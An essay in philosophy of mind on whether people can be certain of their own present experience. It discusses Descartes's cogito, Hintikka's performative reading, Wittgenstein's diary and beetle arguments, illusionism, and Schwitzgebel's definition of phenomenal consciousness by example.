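# Certainty of One's Own Experience: Is It Knowledge of a Fact or a Belief About One's Mind?

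## What people claim when they say they are certain of an experience

Most people accept that they could be wrong about nearly anything outside their own minds. Yesterday's conversation might be a false memory, and the coffee cup on the table might be a hologram. But many of them feel that they cannot be wrong about the experience they are having now. Someone with a headache may be wrong about its cause, but it sounds absurd to tell her that her head does not hurt. Philosophers have discussed this certainty at least since Augustine and Descartes, and they disagree about whether it is knowledge of a fact or only a very strong belief about one's own mind. The answer matters for the study of consciousness because some philosophers treat this certainty as a main reason to think that a complete account of how the brain works would leave something out.

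### John's headache and one's own

*Why it’s so hard to talk about Consciousness* (2023), an essay by Rafael Harth on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers what a listener learns when a friend, John, says he has a headache. Strictly, the listener only has to explain why John said so. A real headache is one possible explanation, but John may also be lying so that people will leave him alone.

Suppose someone studying headaches gets one herself. Does she have to explain the fact that she has a headache, or the fact that she believes and says she has one? Harth thinks people split into two camps over this question, and that this split causes most of the arguments about consciousness in which each side fails to understand the other.

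Members of one camp treat their own headaches as they treat John's. They think the fact to be explained is only slightly more than "I claim to have a headache". It is slightly more because a person has more information about her own state than one sentence can convey, but they see nothing special in that extra information. They think the explanation is complete once someone has traced the whole causal chain in the brain that leads to the words "my head hurts". Members of the other camp think the fact to be explained is the headache itself. They hold that a person perceives her own experience directly and so cannot be wrong that it exists, and that a theory which explains only her words leaves out the headache they describe.

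Harth picks two well-known books to represent the camps. In *Consciousness Explained*, Daniel Dennett recommends that scientists treat every report of experience, including their own, as a claim that may or may not be true. In *The Conscious Mind*, David Chalmers writes that people are surer of conscious experience than of anything else in the world, but admits he cannot prove it exists.

Each camp has a reason to find the other slightly ridiculous. People who start from the report point out that others once thought fire, and later life, needed a special ingredient, and were wrong both times. People who start from the experience reply that a scientist must still look at a screen to read the result of an experiment, so all evidence, including any evidence against experience, reaches her as experience.

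Harth's essay is weak evidence about how many people belong to each camp. He illustrates the pattern with an invented conversation, and the only figure he cites is Chalmers's estimate, from "informal surveys", that about two thirds of people lean towards the view that experience needs its own explanation. He also contrasts "I experienced X" with "I claim to have experienced X", but the past tense allows for ordinary lapses of memory, which both camps accept. The harder question is whether someone can be wrong about a headache they have now.

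The dispute is largely about how much functional explanation can cover. To explain a state functionally is to describe what causes it, what it causes and how it processes information. A functional explanation of a headache might begin with a disturbance that sets off nerve signals and end with the person losing concentration, reaching for an aspirin and telling people that her head hurts. People who start from the report expect such an explanation to cover everything, but most who start from the experience doubt this, because they think a complete functional explanation could still leave out how the headache feels.

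### Eight claims that sound alike

"I am certain that I am having this experience" can mean several different things. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, had argued that nobody can know for sure even that they are having their experiences. Kerry Vaughan, unsure which claim Bensinger meant to deny, listed eight on the site and asked which of them Bensinger thought were fallible. The table applies them to a headache.

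| Vaughan's claim | An example | How the speaker might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I am, I exist | I exist | Hard to see how, if somebody is making the claim |
| I am thinking | I am wondering about my head | Hard to see how, if wondering is thinking |
| I am having an experience | I feel something | Perhaps nobody has felt states of the kind the speaker has in mind |
| I am experiencing X | What I feel is a headache | The feeling is really pressure, or dread |
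| I experienced X | I had a headache this morning | Memory fails |
| I am experiencing X because there is an X-producing thing in the world | My head hurts because my hat is tight | Something else is the cause |
| I believe X | I believe that my hat is tight | The speaker does not really believe it |
| I am having the experience of believing X | It feels like something to believe it | Believing has no feel of its own |

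Each claim adds a new way of being wrong, so settling one does not settle the next. A person who doubts that she is thinking defeats her own doubt, because doubting is thinking. Descartes built his most famous argument on this pattern. Doubting that she is having an experience defeats itself only if doubting is an experience, which depends on what "experience" means. Moving from "I feel something" to "what I feel is a headache" also requires her to classify the feeling. She can be sure that something is going on in her head and still hesitate between pain and pressure.

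"I believe X" breaks the list's apparent order from safe claims to risky ones. A person still believes that Paris is in France while she sleeps, and she need not feel anything to believe it. Many philosophers also accept that people have unconscious beliefs, which cannot be found by introspection. Someone could therefore be a poor judge of her beliefs even if she is an excellent judge of her feelings. The reverse matters more for the dispute between Harth's camps, because a person who is right that she believes her head hurts has not shown that it hurts.

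Bensinger was willing to grant that words such as "thinking" and "experience" refer to something real under some interpretation. When he gave "Phenomenal consciousness exists" as an example of a sentence he would not call certain, Vaughan replied, "I don't know what this means", and asked for a paper or article that precisely defined the claim or its terms.

### What "experience" means

An experience is usually defined as a state that there is something it is like to be in. François Kammerer's typical examples, in *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, are smelling a rose, seeing a red cherry and feeling pain at the dentist's. Philosophers call a creature that has such states phenomenally conscious, and they call the felt qualities of the states phenomenal properties, or qualia. The sceptic in Harth's invented conversation finds this unhelpful. He answers that he has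 internal representations and some access to them, but cannot tell whether this is what the other speaker means.

An experience is different from a belief about it. A newborn baby, for example, can presumably be in pain before it has any beliefs about pain. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, calls beliefs about experiences phenomenal beliefs, and he focuses on those a person holds about what she is feeling now, such as the belief that she is in pain. People who say they are certain of a headache are claiming certainty about the belief that they have one, since the headache itself is neither true nor false.

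Phenomenal realism is Chalmers's name for the view that felt qualities exist and that the concept of them cannot be reduced to physical or functional concepts. A phenomenal realist sees no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no experience, but need not believe that zombies are possible or that the mind is made of anything non-physical. Many materialists are phenomenal realists. They think the feel of a headache is a physical property, although reflecting on the concepts alone would not reveal this.

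Illusionists deny that there are such qualities. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, explains the position by asking how scientists might respond to someone who seems to move objects by thought alone. They could accept the power and revise physics to account for it, accept it and look for a known force that explains it, or conclude that there is no such power and look for the trick. Frankish recommends the third response to consciousness. He thinks that introspection, the means by which people learn about their own current mental states, gives them a partial and distorted view of complicated brain states, which they then take to be simple felt qualities.

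Frankish's strong illusionism denies that felt qualities are real, whereas what he calls weak illusionism, a view common among materialists, accepts that they are real but denies that they have some features people credit them with, such as being private or infallibly known. Frankish can still agree that people have headaches in one sense, because he uses "experience" for whatever states the senses directly produce, whether or not those states have a feel. So an illusionist and a realist may both say "I am having an experience" and mean different things.

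### Two kinds of certainty

"Certain" can also mean two things: that a person holds a belief with the highest possible confidence (psychological certainty), or that the belief has the highest possible standing as knowledge (epistemic certainty). Kammerer points out that each can occur without the other.

People are often sure without being entitled to be. Andrew Moon, in *Certainty*, mentions Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous. Fred could be certain of this without having any good evidence. Conversely, a student might work through a two-line proof, see that each step follows, and then waver because her teacher frowned. Her belief has the highest possible standing if any belief does, yet she is not sure of it.

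A person can be unable to give up a belief and still doubt it. Baron Reed's *Certainty* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes a mother who cannot stop believing that her son is innocent of a murder, even though doubt torments her.

Someone who says "I am certain that I have a headache" may be telling others how confident she is. Both of Harth's camps can accept that, and the camp that starts from the report will then ask how the brain produces such confidence. Or she may be claiming that no outside evidence could rightly count against her belief, and the camps disagree about that. Kammerer adds that confidence alone does not set experience apart. People are also very nearly certain that they have two hands, and he is very nearly certain that he is not the Queen of the United Kingdom, but nobody thinks this certainty makes these facts mysterious.

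### Infallible, indubitable, incorrigible, self-intimating

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Introspection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) distinguishes four more precise ideas with which philosophers have tried to define the special standing. Suppose a woman judges that she has a headache.

- Her judgment is infallible if it cannot be false when she makes it.
- It is indubitable if she cannot doubt it when she makes it.
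- It is incorrigible if nobody else could ever show it to be false.
- The headache is self-intimating if she cannot have it without judging that she has it.

Someone who is infallible about her headaches never believes she has one when she doesn't, but she might still overlook some, for instance while absorbed in a film. If headaches were also self-intimating, she would notice every one. People tend to run these two claims together in everyday talk. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?* defends the claim that people cannot be wrong about their own experience, using hunger as an example. In Alexander's view, someone who says he is not hungry is either right or lying, and never honestly thinks he feels no hunger when he does. That makes the judgment "I am not hungry" infallible. It also means that a hungry man cannot sincerely deny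 his hunger, which is close to self-intimation, though he might simply have formed no opinion.

An incorrigible judgment can be false. Schwitzgebel imagines a person who concludes after careful thought that she is in severe pain, although she looks relaxed and a scan finds no activity in the brain areas that usually go with pain. Even if defenders of incorrigibility are right that nobody who knows all this could reasonably overrule her, she might not be in pain.

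Being unable to doubt a belief does not guarantee that it is well founded. Reed asks whether a person who cannot doubt a belief has good reasons for her inability. If she has none, her certainty is only psychological. If she has some, those reasons support the belief, and her inability to doubt it adds no further support.

Infallibility is not enough for knowledge. Truths of arithmetic could not have been otherwise, so someone who guesses one correctly holds a belief that could not have been false, but she does not know it, because she only guessed. Anyone who proves that beliefs about present experience cannot be false must still explain why the people who hold them know them to be true.

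The word "incorrigible" is especially easy to misread in this literature because writers use it in different senses. Richard Rorty and Dennett use it, as above, for what nobody else can correct. Chalmers uses it in his 2003 paper to mean infallible. Reed uses it for a belief that its owner cannot give up.

### Three questions

The dispute over certainty is about what a person claims when she says she is certain of her experience, whether that claim could be false, and whether a functional explanation can account for what the claim is about.

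Whether people can be wrong about their own experiences and whether a functional explanation can fully account for those experiences are largely separate questions. A philosopher might define a headache as whatever state leads people to judge sincerely that their head hurts. It would then be very hard to be wrong about having a headache, and a functional explanation would cover headaches completely. A phenomenal realist might be convinced that no functional explanation will ever capture how a headache feels, and also think that people often misjudge their own feelings. The meaning of "experience" has to be settled first, because "I am having an experience" is a modest truth in Frankish's sense of the word but the disputed claim in Chalmers's.

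## What Descartes's argument proves and what it does not

René Descartes published the best-known argument for certainty about one's own mind in his *Meditations* of 1641. He wanted a certain foundation for the sciences, so he set aside every belief he could find a reason to doubt. He concluded "I am, I exist", a result better known as "I think, therefore I am". A few paragraphs later he adds that he cannot be wrong that he seems to see a light. These are two arguments, though readers often treat them as one. Anyone who says she cannot be wrong about her headache is relying on something like the second argument, which needs a premise that the first does not.

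### The deceiver

Descartes starts with ordinary reasons for doubt. His senses have sometimes misled him, and he has dreamed that he was sitting dressed by the fire when he was in bed. He even wonders whether he might go wrong every time he adds two and three. Finally he imagines a powerful and cunning spirit that does all it can to deceive him, so that the sky, colours, sounds and his own hands may all be illusions.

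In the Second Meditation, Descartes looks for a belief he cannot doubt even if a powerful spirit is deceiving him. He has persuaded himself that there are no bodies and no minds, and he asks whether it follows that he does not exist either. He answers that if he convinced himself of something, he certainly existed. If the spirit is deceiving him, he must also exist, because the spirit needs somebody to deceive. He concludes that "I am, I exist" is true whenever he says it or thinks it.

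Descartes immediately limits the claim by admitting that he does not yet understand what this "I" is. He reviews his former beliefs about himself and finds that eating, walking and perceiving all seem to need a body, which the deceiving spirit may have invented. Only thinking is left, and it guarantees his existence only while he is thinking. He therefore calls himself a thinking thing, and leaves open for now whether that thing might be his body.

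Descartes then widens the meaning of "thinking". A thinking thing doubts, understands and wills, but it also imagines and has sensations. He says that he is now seeing a light, hearing a noise and feeling heat. He objects that he may be asleep, but replies that he certainly seems to see, hear and grow hot, and that "this cannot be false." Scholars often call this step *videre videor*, Latin for "I seem to see". Descartes thinks that sensation, in this narrow sense, is simply a form of thinking.

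### A belief that makes itself true

Descartes's argument from thinking works because judging is a kind of thinking, so anyone who judges that she is thinking is right. Even if the deceiver causes her to make this judgment, he makes her think in doing so, and if she thinks, she exists.

Anyone who judges "I exist" is right because making the judgment requires existing, however well or badly she observes her own mind. Similarly, anyone who says "I am here now" is right, because "here" means wherever the speaker is. A hiker lost in fog can say it with complete confidence and still not know where she is. What she says could also have been false, since she might have stayed at home. In the same way, Descartes might never have existed, but he could not have thought that he existed and been wrong.

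Bensinger doubts that anyone can be certain of having experiences, but he accepts that a deceiver could not trick a thinker into falsely believing that she is a thinker. He compares this to picking up a box that is not a box. Logic alone rules out both. He suspects that because the logic is so easy, people conclude more from it than follows.

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, objects that infallibility is easy to achieve. The spoken words "I'm speaking" are true whenever someone says them, and so is the message "I'm holding two flags" when a signaller sends it with two flags. A judgment is infallible in this way if making it requires the conditions that make it true. It would be just as true if it came from bad reasoning or a stroke. Schwitzgebel concludes that such cases are no evidence of how accurately people observe their own minds. He also thinks few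 judgments about one's own mind are infallible even in this way. "I'm thinking" qualifies, and perhaps "I'm thinking of a pink elephant", but "I'm not angry" does not, because an angry person can sincerely make that judgment.

Schwitzgebel is right about introspection, but a trivial truth can still be known, and at this stage Descartes wanted only one belief that survives the deceiver. A reader who follows his reasoning also understands why the belief "I exist" cannot be false. A computer program that only prints "I exist" would print a truth every time it ran, without checking or understanding anything. The reader is in a better position than the program, and than a person who guesses a sum correctly.

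It is unclear whether Descartes counted the certainty of his own existence as knowledge in the full sense. Lex Newman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, points out that Descartes calls it *cognitio*, the word he also uses for an atheist's grasp of geometry, which he says is not true knowledge (*scientia*). In the Third Meditation, Descartes lists his own existence alongside two plus three equalling five as something he cannot doubt while he attends to it. When his attention moves elsewhere, he can again wonder whether his mind is defective and goes wrong even about what seems most evident. Other passages suggest that his belief in his own existence is safe from all doubt, and scholars disagree about which to follow.

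### Inference or performance

The word "therefore" makes "I think, therefore I am" look like an inference. In modern logic it might have the form

B(a) ⊃ (∃x)(x = a),

which means that if a certain individual, *a*, has the property B (here, thinking), then there is something identical with *a*. In other words, if I think, I exist. The logician Jaakko Hintikka, in *Cogito, ergo sum*, a paper first published in 1962, grants that standard logic can prove this formula but argues that the proof does not help Descartes. Standard logic takes for granted that every name stands for something that exists, so anyone who writes "I think" as B(a) has already assumed that she exists. Without the assumption the proof fails. Hamlet thought about a great many things, Hintikka remarks, and it does not follow that Hamlet existed.

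"I think, therefore I am" works equally well with any other property in place of thinking. The philosopher Pierre Gassendi, in his objections to Descartes, said that "I walk, therefore I am" was just as good an inference. Descartes could reply that a deceiver can make someone falsely believe that she is walking, but that reply relies on the certainty of "I think", which the inference does not explain.

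Hintikka offers a different reading, on which Descartes becomes certain that he exists by trying to think that he does not and finding that the attempt defeats itself. Hintikka calls a sentence existentially inconsistent for a person to utter if it contradicts the statement that this person exists. His example is "De Gaulle does not exist". Anybody else could say this without absurdity, even if it were false, but de Gaulle could not. "I do not exist" is absurd in this way for everyone. Nothing is wrong with the sentence itself, but a person who asserts it, even silently, defeats her own assertion. Hintikka calls the absurdity performative because it depends on the act of asserting the sentence.

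Hintikka's reading of the argument as a performance explains why nobody can sensibly deny her own existence. Critics reply that it doesn't explain why thinking about lunch, for example, should show a person that she exists. Explaining that requires the premise that whatever thinks exists, which makes the argument an inference again. Hintikka later agreed that the argument could be both an inference and a performance.

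Descartes writes "therefore" in arguing for his existence, but he told his critics that he did not deduce it by a syllogism and instead recognised it "by a simple intuition of the mind". Newman sees no conflict here, because people can grasp a simple inference in one step. *Descartes' Flash of Insight* proposes instead that people discover the truth without inferring it, and that Descartes sets it out as an inference only when he has to explain it to someone who has not seen it. This second explanation seems more natural.

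### Whether there is an "I", and whether it feels anything

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German thinker, objected that "I am thinking" claims too much. He thought Descartes should have said "it thinks", as one says "it flashes" of lightning. Bertrand Russell agreed, and thought the argument should have started from "there are thoughts". He called the word "I" grammatically convenient but denied that it describes anything given in experience. On this view, Descartes is entitled to claim "there is pain" but not "I am in pain", which claims more.

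Descartes can be defended by reading his "I" modestly. He says straight away that he does not know what the "I" is, so he may mean only whatever is having this thought. On that reading, "I exist" adds to "there is a thought" only that a thought must be somebody's or something's. Lichtenberg could still ask why that is so, but the addition is small, since it implies nothing about the thinker's name or past, or about whether she will exist in a minute.

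Newman reports a more ambitious reply, that being in pain includes a point of view, so a person who attends to her pain finds that it is hers. That may be true, but it is a claim about how pain feels, and believing it does not make it true. Someone who defends the "I" this way already relies on certainty about experience, so she cannot use the argument from thinking to justify that certainty.

*Descartes' Flash of Insight* locates the "I" in Descartes's struggle with the deceiver. Bernard Williams had objected that Descartes, considering only his own consciousness, cannot even conceive of thoughts that occur elsewhere. The article replies that Descartes suspects another being of putting thoughts into his mind, and that he examines and resists them as himself. But Descartes invented the deceiver. Imagining an opponent requires the idea of another thinker, which may answer Williams, but it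 does not show what kind of thing is doing the imagining.

"Thinking" raises a similar problem. If we define it purely by function, a being that judges that it is thinking is right, for the same reason as before. The argument does not depend on how thinking feels, so a zombie could use it without error. It therefore does not establish that anybody has felt experience.

A defender might object that Descartes used "thinking" for awareness in general, so the word already implies consciousness. But then the judgment "I am thinking" makes itself true only if it is conscious. Schwitzgebel asks whether anyone could judge unconsciously that she is conscious. He allows that people may know infallibly that they are conscious, but says this would be a very modest success for introspection. It is plausible that such a judgment must be conscious, but this depends on a view about what judging is, which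 the deceiver story does not supply. In *Am I Certain That I Exist?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn similarly asks whether the premise "I think", if it means "I am a thinker", also implies that I am a rational one. Giving "thinking" a richer meaning makes it harder for a person to guarantee that she is thinking just by judging that she is.

### "I seem to see"

When Descartes says of his seeming to see a light that "this cannot be false", he could mean either that the seeming cannot be false or that his judgment about it cannot be false.

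Newman takes Descartes's claim of certainty to be about the seeming itself. Descartes thinks that a judgment requires the intellect to perceive an idea and the will to assent to it. Someone who merely seems to see a light has not yet assented to anything, so she has made no mistake. This is correct, but it leaves open whether she could be wrong when she goes on to judge that she seems to see a light.

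Newman thinks Descartes allowed that people can be mistaken about the present contents of their own minds, although the opposite view is often called Cartesian. In the *Principles of Philosophy* Descartes writes that people often make mistakes even in their judgments about pain, because they suppose that something in the painful spot resembles the sensation. This is weak evidence for Newman's interpretation, since a person can be wrong about what is in her foot and right that it hurts. Newman has a better example, in which a woman judges that she seems to see a hen with 247 speckles. She may well be confused. Judging that she seems to see a hen with two speckles is much easier, but it is the same kind of judgment.

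Descartes's argument from thinking does not show that a person cannot be wrong about her own headache. A woman who judges that she seems to see a light is certainly thinking, but it does not follow that she seems to see a light. Descartes's claim that sensation is a form of thinking does not establish this either. If all sensations are thoughts, then anyone who has a sensation is thinking, but it does not follow that anyone who thinks she has a sensation has it. Similarly, everyone who owns a dog owns an animal, but an animal owner may have only a cat.

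The missing premise is that whenever someone judges that she seems to see a light, she does seem to see one. Schwitzgebel attacks a premise of this kind with a modern version of Descartes's deceiver: alien neurosurgeons who directly produce the judgment that one is having a reddish experience while suppressing the experience. He sees no reason to call this impossible unless one already assumes that such judgments are infallible. The premise would be nearly guaranteed if seeming to see a light were only an inclination to judge that there is one, but then the certainty would no longer concern anything felt.

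The readings of Descartes's first argument do not supply the premise either. If "I think, therefore I am" is an inference, it can also start from "I seem to see a light." Descartes argues this way later in the Second Meditation, where he says that the wax in front of him may not be real, but that he must exist if he sees it or thinks he sees it. The argument proves only that he exists, and it is sound even if he is wrong about what he seems to see, because being wrong is also thinking.

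Hintikka's test for absurd assertions does not apply here. "I do not seem to see a light" is consistent with "I exist", so saying it is not self-defeating, even if it is false. *Descartes' Flash of Insight* treats the passage mainly as a claim about the unity of the mind, namely that the "I" that doubts and wills is the same "I" that senses. That would establish whose sensations they are, but not whether a person could misjudge them.

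### Feeling without a feeler

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad replaces Descartes's formula with *Sentio, ergo sentitur*, roughly "I feel, therefore there is feeling", in *Certainty: "Cogito" vs. "Sentio"*, a 2025 blog post that records his exchange with the chatbot GPT-4. He argues that Descartes brings in the self as an extra assumption, which the grammar of the first person makes easy to miss. He considers it as certain as the law of non-contradiction that feeling is going on, but he does not think that this can serve as a foundation for science.

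Harnad claims less than Descartes about who is thinking, but more about what is happening, because his formula replaces thinking with feeling. Denying that any feeling is going on defeats itself only if denying something feels like something. Harnad writes of "a feeling (thinking)", as if the two were the same, and if they are, his formula is as safe as Descartes's. But a philosopher who defines thinking by its function would reject that assumption, and Harnad gives no argument for it in the exchange.

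He also describes the certainty as "I feel (when and while I am feeling)". Taken literally, this is a tautology, true even of a stone, since if a stone is feeling, it feels. The interesting claim is that someone is feeling something now, which the law of non-contradiction does not prove.

Harnad adds that certainty is itself a feeling, and that a person can feel certain of something false. Even so, if certainty is a feeling, no one who is certain that there is feeling can be mistaken, because that certainty is an example of it. The claim would then be self-verifying, like Descartes's. The weak point is the assumption that certainty must be felt. If certainty is only the highest degree of confidence, and confidence is a matter of how a belief affects reasoning and action, a person could be certain that there is feeling without feeling anything.

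## Whether "I am certain that I am experiencing this" can be given a definite meaning

A woman takes a sip from her cup and says, "I am certain that I am experiencing this." If someone asks what "this" is, she can refuse to describe it and say that she means whatever is going on in her at that moment. Or she can describe it as a taste that only she can feel and that she knows directly. Critics suspect that people who make this claim switch between the two answers. They doubt that one claim can be both safe from error, as it is under the first answer, and important, as it is under the second.

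### Pointing or describing

The suspicion rests on an argument that runs as follows.

1. The woman's words either merely point to whatever is going on in her, or also describe it as something of a certain kind.
2. If they merely point, hardly anything could make them false. But then hardly anything would fail to make them true either, and she has claimed almost nothing.
3. If they describe, they are true only if something in her fits the description.
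4. It is possible that nothing in her fits it, however strongly she feels that something does.
5. So either she is certain of almost nothing, or she could be wrong.

Bensinger gives a version of this argument as his third reason for denying that phenomenal consciousness exists. If "consciousness" were only a label for "that, whatever it is", he argues, then a hat or the entire physical universe could be what it labels. Nobody would accept a hat, so people must already have expectations about what could qualify. He finds at least two in the phrase "red quale" ("quale" is the singular of "qualia"). One is that the experience has an inside, like a vantage point with something in view. The other is that it has one specific hue, although a different hue, or none, would seemingly have done just as well. Descartes's argument for his own existence does not show that anything meets these expectations,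 because a thinker could exist without anything in her that does.

The argument makes pointing without any description look easier than it is. Someone who points at a table and says "this" might mean the table, its colour or the wood, and a listener needs a word such as "colour" to know which. With the coffee, "this" could be the taste, the warmth or the drinker's good mood. Chalmers explains his own pointing concept as "this quality, whatever it happens to be", and the word "quality" rules out objects such as a hat. So the choice is between thinner and richer descriptions, and even a thin one has some content.

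The argument also moves too quickly from "her words describe something" to "she could be wrong". "I am thinking" describes the speaker, yet nobody can judge it falsely, because judging is thinking. A description can be safe from error if something guarantees that it fits. Bare pointing doesn't guarantee this, since it ensures only that something is there. A defender of the certainty could look for a definition of "experience" that nobody has reason to doubt and that still captures what the dispute is about, or argue that people's relation to their experiences is so close that no mistake is possible.

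Chalmers takes the second course, and he agrees that pointing and describing are different. He uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. When Mary first sees something red, she can think of its look simply as "this quality". She also learns what red looks like, which gives her what Chalmers calls a pure phenomenal concept, an idea of what the quality is in itself. She can then think "this quality is such-and-such", which is news to her. Chalmers compares Jack, whom Jill has promised to show her favourite shape. When she shows him a circle, he can think "her favourite shape is this shape", which would have been true whatever she had shown him. He can also think "this shape is a circle", which is true only because she showed him a circle. Mary cannot even establish by reasoning alone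 that anyone ever has the quality she has in mind. So Chalmers needs a guarantee, and he finds one in the claim that an experience can be part of the thought about it.

Many physicalists, who think that everything about the mind is physical, prefer to say that the concept of felt redness refers to its object without describing it. James Tartaglia explains this strategy in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*. The name "Phosphorus", an old name for Venus, suggests something that appears in the morning, but on this view the concept of felt redness suggests nothing about its object, so it cannot conflict with physics. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, reports Tartaglia's objection that the concept does describe its object, as something qualitative and subjective.

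Jesse Prinz, another philosopher in the same exchange, argues that people learn words for feelings from examples. If the examples have physical correlates, the words refer to those correlates, and felt qualities are real. Frankish replies that people can learn a word from examples and still attach a description to it. Villagers once learned the word "witch" partly by having neighbours pointed out to them, even though there were no witches.

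### The diary and the beetle

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that anyone could give a word a meaning just by attending to an inner experience. He imagines a man who keeps a diary of a recurring sensation. The man concentrates on the sensation, writes "S", and resolves to write "S" every time it comes back. Some days later he writes "S" again. The only test of whether this entry is correct is his impression that the sensation is the same, and he has nothing to check that impression against. Whatever seems right to him will count as right, so Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here.

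In a second story, everyone has a box and calls what is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says he knows what a beetle is only from looking at his own. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing at all. If these people can still use the word "beetle" with each other, its meaning cannot depend on what is in the boxes. Wittgenstein rejects the idea that "pain" works as the name of a private object, but he does not conclude that people have no pains.

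Wittgenstein suggests a different account of how people come to talk about pain. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences. These words replace the crying and do not describe it. Philosophers call such an utterance an avowal. On this account, it makes no sense to say "I know I am in pain", except perhaps as a joke. Other people can doubt or find out that someone is in pain, but the person in pain cannot, and Wittgenstein thinks the word "know" has no use where doubt and discovery are impossible. If this is right, the woman who says she is certain of her experience of coffee is close to someone who says "mmm". Nobody can prove "mmm" false, but this is not because the speaker observes her own mind well.

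Children may well learn to say "I am in pain" in place of crying, but people also use the sentence in ways they could not use a cry. A patient can say, "If I am in pain tonight, I will take the tablets," without expressing any pain, and a nurse who hears "I am in pain" can infer that somebody on the ward is. Both uses require a sentence that can be true or false. A simpler explanation of why "I know that I am in pain" sounds odd is that people rarely say what nobody would question. "I know that I have a head" sounds just as odd, though people do know that they have heads.

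Chalmers answers the diary argument by denying that a person must be able to recognise a quality when it returns in order to have a meaningful concept of it. Even if the woman with the coffee cannot tell tomorrow whether the taste is the same, she may still have thought something about it today. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that the difficulty arises today as well, because a judgment that nobody could get wrong is not really a judgment. But the woman also uses her concept in thoughts that may be false, such as the thought that tomorrow's cup will taste like this, and that seems enough to give the concept some meaning. The thought that coffee tastes like this to her brother would help less, because people convinced by the beetle story doubt that such comparisons mean anything.

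Pointing inward may not have to be private. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, agrees with the philosopher Irwin Goldstein about this and describes a man who groans and holds the right side of his head. His friend Mai tells him that he has a migraine, and he attaches the word to the pain he is attending to. Mai cannot feel the pain, but she can tell that he has it and could correct him if he used the word for a stomach ache. Niikawa adds that if pointing inward did fail, we would lose only one way of explaining "phenomenal consciousness".

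### "Something it is like"

The usual definition of experience uses the phrase "something it is like", which comes from Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel applies the phrase to whole creatures. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not to be a cup.

Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts that the phrase "what it's like" explains anything. Mathematicians and physicists define their technical terms, but philosophers explain "phenomenal" as "qualitative", "qualitative" as "feely", and "feely" as "what-it's-like", which is circular. Ordinary people do say "what it's like", but Mandik notes that pop stars who sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love show little sign of attributing a special kind of property to love. He has never come across "there is something it's like" outside philosophy.

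Other philosophers, such as Jonathan Farrell and Daniel Stoljar, think that Nagel's phrase belongs to ordinary language. Niikawa adopts Stoljar's analysis, on which a state is phenomenally conscious exactly when being in it makes a person feel some way because of what the state is, and not by accident. An unconscious wish to do something wrong might happen to make a person feel sick, but that would not make the wish an experience. On this analysis, someone who denies that headaches are experiences has to say that having a headache, like having a hair fall out, doesn't feel like anything. Niikawa thinks that not even illusionists would say this.

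He is probably right, but illusionists can agree without conceding much. Frankish distinguishes a functional sense of "what it is like", in which a person's experiences are like something for her if processes in her brain represent them and so give her information about them. He accepts that experiences are like something in this sense but denies that they are in the sense that implies felt qualities. The analysis leaves the same difficulty with the word "feels", which both sides can use while meaning different things by it.

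Ned Block, who made "phenomenal consciousness" a standard term in the 1990s, admitted that he could not define it without circularity and said that this did not embarrass him. He offered synonyms and examples instead. Many good words are equally hard to define. Few people could define "red" for someone who had never seen it, yet red things exist. Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) agrees that it is easier to give examples of qualia than to define them, and begins with the look of a glass of milk at sunset. But Dennett argues that nothing has the special properties that philosophers attribute to qualia. The verb in his title, which he made from the name of the philosopher W. V. Quine, means to firmly deny the existence of something that seems real.

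### Schwitzgebel's list

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, a 2016 reply to Frankish, Schwitzgebel tries to turn Block's refusal into a method. He thinks philosophers cannot define phenomenal consciousness by breaking the concept into parts, because it has none. Defining it by its function or causes would take sides in ongoing disputes, and synonyms are as unclear as the original term. He therefore defines it by example, as most people would explain the word "furniture".

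Schwitzgebel's positive examples include seeing, hearing, feeling a headache, picturing the Eiffel Tower, sudden fear on the road, craving a dessert and dreaming. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the release of growth hormone, and knowing that six times four is twenty-four while not thinking about it. Another is a picture shown for a few milliseconds and then covered, so that the viewer never sees it, although it may still affect what she does. Phenomenal consciousness is then the most obvious thing, to ordinary thinking about minds, that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. He warns readers not to be clever about this, since normal children who learn "rectangle" from drawings in blue ink don't conclude that rectangles have to be blue.

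Schwitzgebel says that experiences, so defined, need not be simple, private, impossible to describe, immediately known or non-physical. He adds one condition, that people must be able to wonder, at least for a while, how consciousness relates to the brain and to behaviour. In the same way, someone can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the horizontal axis before working out that it never does. He therefore rejects any definition of experience as whatever disposes people to judge that they have experiences. He can wonder whether a snail is conscious, although a snail presumably makes no judgments about its experience, and a definition should not settle that question in advance.

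Schwitzgebel's definition gives "I am experiencing something" a substantive but modest meaning, though it does not make the claim infallible. He says the definition would fail if its positive examples had nothing important in common, or if the everyday concept turned out to be broken. Both seem unlikely, but nobody can rule them out just by attending to the taste of coffee, because they concern what that taste shares with fear, dreams and headaches. He aimed to show that experience exists without relying on infallibility, and he may well have succeeded.

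Frankish praises the definition and says that it picks out exactly what theories of consciousness should explain, but he denies that it counts against illusionism. Illusionists accept that people have all the states on Schwitzgebel's list, and even that these states share a feature, which they take to be whatever leads people to judge that the states have felt qualities. Schwitzgebel had said in advance that this was not the obvious feature he meant. But his condition about wondering does not exclude Frankish's answer, because it leaves open what the feature is, just as a person can wonder what water is made of and then learn that it is H₂O.

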